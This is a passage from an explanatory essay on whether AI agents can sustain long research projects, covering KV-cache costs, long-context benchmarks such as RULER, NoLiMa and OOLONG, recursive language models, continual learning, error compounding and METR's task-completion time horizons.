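The agent doesn't necessarily need to remember all 1.44 million tokens it writes in a day, because it may never need most of them again. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a person reads and thinks in words at a rate of roughly 100,000 tokens a working day, so the agent's daily output equals about two weeks of a person's. At the human rate, a year of work comes to about 35 million tokens. If the system records screenshots, at two a second and 250 tokens each, a million tokens cover about half an hour and 10 billion cover eight months. The memory a system needs can therefore depend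 more on how it records its experience than on how long the project takes.

### Why long contexts are expensive

For every token, each layer of a standard language model computes three sets of numbers, called queries, keys and values. The attention operation compares the newest token's queries with the keys of all earlier tokens, then mixes in the earlier values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. The system stores the keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step.

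The cache grows with every token. A model with the layout of Llama-3 70B has 80 layers, each of which stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers per token. At two bytes a number, one token takes

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes}$$

With Llama-3 70B's design, the key-value cache for a million tokens would take about 328 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes that the weights occupy. This is an extrapolation, because the model accepts far fewer tokens than that. Many users can share one copy of the weights, but each user's context needs its own cache.

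The arithmetic per token grows with context length as well. Passing one token through the parameters takes about $2N$ operations, or $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ for this model, however long the text is. With $n$ tokens already in the context, attention adds about $4 \times 80 \times 8192 \times n$ operations, where 8192 is the total length of a token's queries in one layer. The two operation counts are equal at around 53,000 tokens. At a million tokens, attention takes almost 19 times as much arithmetic as everything else. Newer designs reduce both storage and arithmetic, often by letting each token attend to only part of the text or by compressing the keys and values.

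Prices reflect some of this cost. In March 2026, the programmer Simon Willison noted that Google charged more for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts above 200,000 tokens and OpenAI charged more for GPT-5.4 prompts above 272,000, while Anthropic had stopped charging extra for its full million-token window. Google DeepMind had earlier decided not to release a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it cost too much to run, according to Epoch AI.

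Longer contexts also tend to lower the quality of a model's work. One reason is dilution. Attention weights add up to one, so every extra token competes with the useful ones. If a relevant token's match score is higher than all the others by a margin $m$, and the others are equal, its share of the attention is

$$w = \frac{e^m}{e^m + n - 1}$$

With a margin of 10, the relevant token gets 69% of the attention in a context of 10,000 tokens but only 2% in a context of a million. A model can learn larger margins and has many layers in which to find the token, but it needs training on long texts to do so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a February 2026 interview with Patel that quality may fall when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then offers it with longer ones. He regards this as an engineering problem that developers can solve by training on longer contexts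 and learning to serve them. Material that resembles the right answer can also mislead a model, as can its own earlier mistakes.

### Measuring effective context

In the simplest test, a model must find one sentence, the "needle", hidden in a long unrelated text. Leading models now do this reliably even in a million tokens. RULER, which Hsieh and colleagues released in 2024, adds tasks such as finding several needles, following a chain of references and picking out the most common words. It defines a model's effective length as the longest input at which the model still scores above a fixed level.

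In needle-in-a-haystack tests, a model can often find the planted fact by matching words in the question. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark by Modarressi and colleagues, removes those matching words. The text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its window. The research team at Chroma, a database company, popularised the name "context rot" for this general decline. They tested 18 models in 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that performance "grows increasingly unreliable as input length grows" (quoted in Lockwood's *Long context*).

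Coding tests are closer to research work. In *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, nrehiew tested 2025 models on the LongCodeEdit benchmark at different input lengths. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept high, stable performance up to 128,000 tokens, the longest input tested. The limit was somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4 and less than 32,000 for Kimi K2.

Newer models do much better on at least some tests. In OpenAI's MRCR, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce its answer to a particular one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, with eight such requests and between 512,000 and a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 96.3%. Models with the same advertised window can differ widely. At a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% and a Gemini model 26.3%, according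 to AI Central's *The million token models*. The comparison site CodingFleet lists 32.2% for Opus 4.6's successor, Opus 4.7. Both sets of figures are second-hand, but if the Opus 4.7 figure is right, a newer model can make worse use of its window than the model it replaces.

MRCR is still a test of finding things, and a model that passes it may fail when it has to use the whole text. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2026) argue in *Recursive Language Models* that effective context can only be defined for a particular task. In their tests, GPT-5 scored 44.0% on a task from the OOLONG benchmark in which the answer depends on nearly every line of a 131,000-token text. It scored 0.1% on their harder version, OOLONG-Pairs, in which the answer depends on nearly every *pair* of entries. That was at just 32,000 tokens, though GPT-5 had handled four times that length on LongCodeEdit and its window holds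 272,000.

The agent that is speeding up training faces both kinds of task. It has to retrieve only one item to find the note about batch size, but it has to consider 44,850 pairs to check whether any two of its 300 experiments contradict each other. So an agent with an excellent MRCR score could recall any experiment when asked and still miss a pattern across all of them.

### The case for learning on the job

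The strongest argument for premise 3 is that people get good at a job by learning many things that are never recorded. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) based this argument partly on more than a hundred hours of building language-model tools for his podcast. The models were mediocre at tasks like choosing clips from a transcript, and he had no way to make them improve with practice as his editors had. He argued that human workers are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements.

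Patel compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before trying. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become. Models do learn within a session. After Patel rewrote a few paragraphs of an essay, for example, the model's next suggestions improved. But models lose that understanding when the session ends, and summaries save only part of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an optimisation it had worked out with him because the summary left out the reason for the change.

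The agent with the batch-size problem could fail this way. A summary might record that large batches need a slow start but leave out the reason. When the agent later changes the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into adjustments), it can't tell whether the warning still applies.

Patel concluded from this that if AI progress stopped entirely, the models of mid-2025 would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he applied the argument to self-improvement. He finds it very implausible that laboratories could, as some people expect, first train an automated researcher that lacks a child's learning abilities and then have it discover how to learn from experience, a problem people have failed to solve for most of a century. He also argues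 that laboratories would have little reason to train models laboriously on web browsers and spreadsheets, as they do now, if they expected the models to pick up such skills by themselves.

Epoch AI also argues that long contexts would help in teaching models to choose research directions. A researcher may need months to find out whether a choice was good, so reinforcement learning would require many attempts of that length, which long contexts would allow and help check. Such long attempts would also slow research, because a developer who needs weeks to see whether a new training method works can't try many methods in a year. In Burtsev's model of the whole research loop, this would lengthen the delay $\tau$ between a discovery and its benefit.

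Amodei disagrees about how much of this learning a model needs. He told Patel that broad pre-training, reinforcement learning and learning within the context might be enough for AI with the abilities of "a country of geniuses in a data center". He estimated that a million tokens can hold days or weeks of human learning. As evidence, he said that people using coding agents at Anthropic rarely complain that the agent hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase acts as an external memory. Amodei took this as support for his view, arguing that if a model can learn from reading the code what a new employee would take six months to learn, then reading can replace that part of learning on the job.

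Patel's examples are video editing and music, where much of the skill is hard to put into words, but he allows that summaries work better in software engineering because so much of it is text. That concession matters a lot for AI research, which is also mostly code, logs and papers. However, judging which failed experiment deserves another try may be hard to put into words too.

There is less reason to believe that a system must learn like a person before it can discover how to build one that does. Engineers regularly build machines that do things they can't do themselves. A laboratory's staff can also remember what its models fail to retain. Amodei estimated in the same interview that coding models were already making Anthropic's work 15 to 20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. If that estimate is roughly right, a system that can't learn on the job can still contribute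 to its successor. A fully automated laboratory would need another way to retain what human staff now remember.

### Memory outside the window

Models usually continue past the end of a context window by compaction, which means summarising their work so far and carrying on from the summary. Each round can lose more detail. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an experimental alternative to compaction for GPT-6 Astra. The model keeps notes from one window to the next and can search the earlier windows, so it can recover a test result missing from its notes. This would have let Claude Code find the missing reason for Patel's optimisation if it had searched for it, but an agent has little reason to search for a problem when its notes give no sign that one arose.

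Recursive Language Models keep even the user's input out of the context window. The system stores the input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only a few facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and pass the pieces to other model calls. The code saves the results in more variables, and the model reads only a short extract of what the code prints. To check its 300 experiments for contradictions, the agent could write a loop that gives each pair to a fresh copy of the model and collects any contradictions found.

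Alex Zhang and colleagues compared this method with several others on four tasks, each scored out of 100: questions about code, questions that require finding facts among 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million tokens), OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs.

| Model and method | Code | Documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 with summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
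| GPT-5, input as a variable, no calls to other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, full recursive method | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B alone | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, full recursive method | 26.0 | 2.0 | 24.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, same method after training | 32.0 | 14.0 | 32.0 | 5.2 |

GPT-5 scored zero on the documents because they didn't fit in its window, so summarising is the fairer comparison. GPT-5-nano, a weaker model, wrote the summaries to save money, which may have lowered the summary score of 70.5. For finding facts, moving the input out of the window provides nearly all the benefit. The calls to other models matter more when the answer depends on every line. Without them, GPT-5 scored lower on OOLONG than when it read the text directly. GPT-5 also did slightly better on short inputs without the recursive method, which suggests that a model should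 use its window when the text is short enough.

The results for Qwen3-8B connect this premise to the one about model scale. External memory helped the small model even before it had practiced the method, raising its OOLONG score from 0 to 24.0, but it still made many mistakes in handling the text. Alex Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model using the method on unrelated tasks. They report a 28.3% improvement, the median of the relative gains on the four tasks. The trained model still scored only 14.0 on the documents, where the 480-billion-parameter model scored 44.7, less than half of GPT-5's score with the same scaffold. So external memory can make up for a short window, but a model also has to be good at deciding what to search for and how to divide the work.

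All these tests used text that existed before the model started. An agent in a long project writes its own record as it works, and that record may be misleading. If the agent wrongly concluded on the first day that large batches never work, perfect recall would not correct the mistake.

### What recursion can do in principle

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that recursion can greatly reduce the context a model needs at any one time. The paper's model has two commands. "Call" pauses the current work and starts a new context containing only a subproblem. "Return" ends that context and passes back its answer without the reasoning behind it. A subproblem can make calls of its own, which may leave many contexts paused, but the model works on only one at a time.

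One version of the proof turns a long calculation into many small questions. The contents of a memory cell in a simple computer depend on what that cell and its neighbours held one step earlier. To find what a cell holds at step 1,000,000, the model can ask what that cell and its neighbours held at step 999,999, giving each question to a fresh context. Each context needs the original problem, the step number and the cell's position. For a calculation of a trillion steps, the step number takes only 40 binary digits, whereas writing out every step in one context would require room for about a trillion tokens.

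In general, for an input of length $n$ and an active context of length $S(n) \ge n$,

$$\mathsf{TIME}\left(2^{O(S(n))}\right) \subseteq \mathsf{RM}\left(O(S(n))\right)$$

The left side is the set of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in $S(n)$. The right side is the set of problems that a recursive model can solve with no single context longer than a fixed multiple of $S(n)$. An ordinary model with a context of length $S(n)$ can solve only problems that take up to about $S(n)^2$ steps. With summarising, a model can solve any problem whose working memory fits in the context, however long the calculation takes. Yang and colleagues prove that no method confined to one context can solve more problems than summarising, and neither can recursion to a fixed depth. Under standard assumptions, only recursion to unlimited depth can solve more.

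The theorem depends on conditions that a real research project may not meet. The active context must be at least as long as the input, so the proof gives no way to fit a huge codebase into a small window. It also sets no limit on time or on storage for the paused contexts. If every question leads to three more, going back 20 steps takes about 3.5 billion questions. Saving the answers would avoid most of the repetition, but the basic model doesn't do this. The proof shows that weights exist with which a small, idealised model carries out every step exactly, but not that training would find them or that a model could tolerate occasional errors over billions of calls. It also assumes that a known procedure can solve the problem, and nobody has one for deciding which AI experiment to run next.

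Alex Zhang and colleagues limited their system to a single level of recursive calls, and it scored 58.0 on OOLONG-Pairs, where summaries scored 0.1. This is consistent with the theorem, although on a simple reading one level of recursion should give no advantage over summaries. The system also stores text in Python variables, which would count towards the space the theorem limits, and a method that works in principle can still be very hard for a real model to use.

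Yang and colleagues also trained models to reason recursively. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to solve logic puzzles by trying a value, recursively solving the simpler puzzle that remained, and going back if that failed. On puzzles harder than any in its training, it was right 64% of the time. GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, was right 48.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their second experiment is a fairer comparison because it gave the same model, with about 3 million parameters, the same amount of training in each of three formats. The task was to reproduce the steps of a program that analyses Go positions on a four-by-four board. When the analysis was longer than any in training, the recursive version reproduced all the steps 38.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% for a version that erased old reasoning and 1.0% for one that kept everything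 in a single context. Organising memory better therefore improved performance without a larger model, but the model had first learned how to break up each problem from an exact solver.

### One model with two kinds of memory

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, then use what it has learned on later levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results with two scaffolds. With the standard scaffold, the model selects which notes to carry forward. The other uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

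| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with OpenAI's context management, but they came from different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the difference was 35.9 points. Astra also scored higher with OpenAI's context management and no reasoning than with the standard scaffold at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run cost about $17,000 with OpenAI's context management, compared with $26,000 with the standard scaffold.

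A larger window doesn't seem to be the explanation. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the same two changes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of dropping it, with a limit of 175,000 tokens. The two limits are about the same length here because most of the record is game grids, in which each character is one token. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth of the output tokens. As with Patel's lost optimisation, the missing information was mostly about why earlier decisions had been made.

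Both settings changed together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the standard scaffold both limited what Astra could remember and put it in unfamiliar conditions. Astra still had some memory under the standard scaffold, because it wrote itself precise notes in its own shorthand. ARC Prize treats the standard scaffold as the fair way to compare models from different companies, and the other as a test of what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it.

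The strength of the model still mattered. With OpenAI's context management, Sol scored only 38.3% and Astra nearly 100%, although Sol's score is for the public games and Astra's is for ARC Prize's semi-private set. A different scaffold might have helped a weaker model more. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% officially. The higher score is self-reported, and the scaffold provided tools as well as memory, because it let the model run commands and work with files. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most research. For premise 3, the results are good evidence that keeping the right information can make an enormous difference even when the window stays the same size, but much weaker evidence about work that lasts for months.

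### Learning in the weights

Some researchers are trying to make language models learn from practice by updating their weights during use. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) presents SEAL, a method in which a model reads a passage and writes its own study material, such as a list of the passage's implications. The system fine-tunes the model on that material and then tests it without the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards study material that leads to better answers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly after training on the passages alone and 47.0% after training on the material it had learned to write.

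SEAL shows that even a fairly small model can learn to store information in its own weights, but the method still depends on a reliable way to grade the updates. The reward came from questions with known answers, and an agent in the middle of a research project has no such questions about what it has just learned. New updates also damaged earlier ones, so after several passages the model did worse on the first. A system that had to learn something every day for a year would need a way to prevent this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting. Mistakes in the weights are also harder to correct than mistakes in a notebook, as with the 9-billion-parameter model that edited itself into producing garbled text.

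Companies are pursuing the idea too. Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, the founders of Engram, said in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that the main obstacle to more useful models is now understanding new and changing contexts rather than raw intelligence. Engram describes its models as "always training". Epoch AI suggests combining a very long context with idle time in which the model reorganises what it has recently learned, perhaps as stored keys and values instead of text.

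Amodei thinks there is a good chance that developers will solve continual learning within a year or two of early 2026. Patel expects human-level continual learning to take five to ten years from late 2025, and he doesn't expect a sudden breakthrough even then. He compares it with learning from examples in the context, which GPT-3 could already do in 2020 and which developers are still improving. He also expects diminishing returns as more copies of a model learn from their work, because the millionth copy doing the same job will rarely encounter anything the others have missed. If he is right, AI systems will gradually acquire the memory that premise 3 requires, and each partial advance will make somewhat longer projects possible.

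## Task length, reliability and scale

A longer project requires more memory and gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. The length of task an agent can finish therefore depends on both model scale and context. A larger model may make mistakes less often at each step, and the record of earlier steps can help or mislead the agent at the next one.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single error ruins the whole task. If the errors are independent, the agent finishes with probability $p^n$. The 50% horizon, $H_{50}$, is the number of steps at which this probability falls to one half. Setting $p^{H_{50}} = 0.5$ and taking logarithms gives

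$$H_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

The approximation works when $p$ is close to 1. It shows that halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

| Success per step | 50% horizon, in steps | Chance of finishing 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 0.004% |
| 98% | 34 | 2% |
| 99% | 69 | 13% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 82% |

On a benchmark of one-step questions, going from 98% to 99.9% accuracy would look like a small gain on a nearly saturated test. On a 200-step task, the same gain at each step raises the success rate from 2% to 82%. A developer who tested a series of models only on 200-step tasks might conclude that an emergent ability had appeared, although the error rate had fallen steadily. A threshold in task length therefore doesn't require a threshold in the underlying ability. The threshold also shifts with the task, since an agent that is right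 99.9% of the time at each step would finish only 14% of 2,000-step projects.

The formula assumes that the agent never recovers from an error. If an agent with 99% accuracy notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and its horizon rises from 69 steps to about 693. The ability to recognise mistakes, which premise 1 requires for judging improvements, can therefore extend the horizon as much as making a tenth as many mistakes.

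### Model size and a model's own mistakes

Most long tasks mix planning, knowledge and execution, so a failure can come from any of the three. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that needs only execution. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge.

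The experiment used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, none of which were allowed to reason before answering. All except the two 4-billion-parameter models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every total right through turn 15. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

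Sinha and colleagues found that larger models could sustain a task for considerably more steps, even though the task required no extra knowledge and the smaller models could already do a single step. This is some of the cleanest evidence that model size by itself extends the length of task a model can complete. They tested at most four sizes per model family and chose not to fit a scaling law. They also tried to match a larger model by taking the majority answer from several attempts by a smaller one, but this helped only a little.

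The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers when they did either task alone. Their accuracy fell when they had to keep a running total, and fell further as the conversation grew. Errors carried over from earlier totals don't fully explain the decline, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

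The researchers suspected that models make more mistakes when their earlier answers contain mistakes. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and the plausible continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. To test this, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower when the record contained more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

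When the earlier turns contained no errors, larger models did better at turn 100, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. The larger models could therefore handle a long context, but errors in that context still hurt their performance.

Two remedies worked. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim at success instead of a likely continuation. They also worked out each new turn afresh, without their old reasoning in view. The other remedy was to show the model only its most recent turns, which gave it fewer mistakes to imitate. That is safe for a running total, where the latest value is all one needs, but a research agent would lose its earlier results. (GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, did better on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept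 more of its past reasoning.)

Asking models to recheck their totals worked less well. The Gemma models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Reasoning also allowed models to do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues found the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If accuracy was constant along the list, these lengths correspond to about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% accuracy per step. A difference of about 0.04 percentage points per step would therefore account for GPT-5's fivefold lead over Claude.

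It is unclear whether the leading agents of 2026 still condition on their own mistakes. Most of them reason before acting, but their work is messier than keeping a running total, and an early wrong conclusion can be much harder to notice. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures on three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, though this count was subjective. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also built on weak early findings, but poor judgement could explain that just as well.

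### How METR measures time horizons

Real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so METR measures their length by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. (It uses the geometric mean, which limits the influence of very slow attempts.) It then runs each AI agent about six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

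$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

$P(t)$ is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% at $t = h$, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 80%.

The figures for 2023 to 2025 in this table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), an update that enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 tasks.

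| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

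In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had inflated recent time horizons by varying amounts. It had originally estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours. The figure for Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, is a lower bound because METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its set of 228 tasks. Only 31 of those tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

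The growth rate of the 50% horizon depends on the starting date. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days. With the enlarged set of tasks, the doubling time was 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Some of the recent acceleration comes from the change of tasks, which lowered GPT-4's estimated horizon by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

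The essay *METR Time Horizons* attributes the acceleration since 2024 mainly to reinforcement learning. It puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, while training compute historically grew three- or fourfold a year. If that is right, model scale can't explain most of the recent gain, and the extra growth should fade once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the compute budget.

The time horizons are less certain than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the series in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

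The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always reflect the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated how difficult each task was for AI systems and compared this with the time humans needed. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small gain in ability, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more. A plot of horizons alone would show both as tenfold jumps, so a modest improvement can look like the crossing of a threshold.

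METR released a successor to this series on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement than on coding.

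### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The compounding formula has a natural counterpart in human time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, counted in the minutes a person would need. Its success rate then halves with each further stretch of length $h$, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample:

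$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two. The model also fixes the ratio between horizons at different success rates, which is the same for every agent. The 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 = 0.322$ times the 50% horizon. For 99% reliability, tasks would have to be about 1/69 as long as the 50% horizon.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to the prediction of Ord's model, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about 4. Claude Opus 4.5 was much further off, with horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, a ratio of nearly 11. Given that 50% horizon, Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes and a 94% success rate on 27-minute tasks. The first published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours and 63 minutes, a ratio of nearly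 14.

One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. An agent that gets through the first hour may have understood the problem and found a working approach. Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, $P(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$, where $s$ sets the time scale and the failure rate falls during the task if $k$ is less than 1. He found $k$ below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). But a $k$ of 0.6 makes the 50% horizon only 6.6 times the 80% horizon. Ord was puzzled that Opus 4.5 had a typical $k$ despite the unusually wide gap between its two horizons.

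Differences between tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate stays constant during each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon over the whole set is then about 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon about 43 minutes, a ratio of nearly 7. Nearly all the short tasks it fails are from the harder half, and nearly all the long tasks it completes are from the easier half. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

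METR's results show that GPT-5's reliability varies greatly among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the constant rate applied equally to all tasks, nearly all would have had mixed results.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the success curve can't show whether an agent's failure rate falls, stays constant or rises during a task. METR's type of curve is compatible with all three when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5.

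Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether an agent's failure rate stays constant, rises or falls during the task. Suppose an agent gets credit only if it succeeds twice in a row. If the failure rate is constant, two successful runs at a two-hour task are exactly as likely as one successful run at a similar four-hour task, so the requirement halves the horizon. If the rate rises, failure is more likely in hours three and four than in hours one and two. Two short runs are then more likely to succeed than one long run, and the horizon shrinks by less than half. If the rate falls, the horizon shrinks by more than half.

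Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no clear sign of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the original set, including Opus 4.5, requiring two successes typically shortened the horizon by only about a quarter, which points to a rising rate. Self-conditioning would have that effect, but so would long tasks that contain harder problems and not just more of them. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. In the newer data, the evidence for a rising rate disappears if one counts only tasks with measured human times.

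The gap between Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons may also be partly noise. METR's 95% interval for its 50% horizon on the original tasks ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and at the bottom of that range the 50% horizon would be only four times the measured 80% horizon. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon roughly followed the earlier trend while its 50% horizon jumped, and that some METR staff also suspected noise in the recent 50% figures. Overall, the most likely explanation seems to be a mixture of easy and hard tasks, with a shortage of long tasks exaggerating its effect. Little evidence supports the idea that agents become more reliable as they work through a task.

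This determines how much an agent in a self-improvement loop can gain by retrying. GPT-5 fails about a third of two-hour tasks on every attempt, so retrying can raise its success rate only to about two thirds. If each attempt instead had an independent 50% chance of success, an agent with a reliable checker would solve 97% of the tasks within five attempts. Retrying makes an agent more dependable on tasks it can sometimes solve, but solving the others takes a better model, a better scaffold or different information.

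### Context and open-ended work

A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent worked or how much context it used. METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. Epoch AI's estimate of how much a person reads and thinks in a day implies that two days of work would fit easily in a million-token window. So a 16-hour horizon doesn't show that a model can use a very long context, and an increase from one hour to 16 need not have come from better memory.

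The tasks do require some continuity. METR excludes work that can be split into independent pieces, so solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what was tried before. But every task is self-contained, and METR compares the agents with people who are new to the project. An employee who has worked on the same code for a year would often finish sooner because of the kind of accumulated knowledge that premise 3 is about.

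A better test of context would hold the model fixed and vary what it can write down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* does part of this by making Astra answer without any written reasoning. It roughly estimates a 50% time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, on different tasks from METR's. This suggests that a strong model can do a good deal of work without writing out its reasoning in context, though the study has no matching figure for Astra with reasoning.

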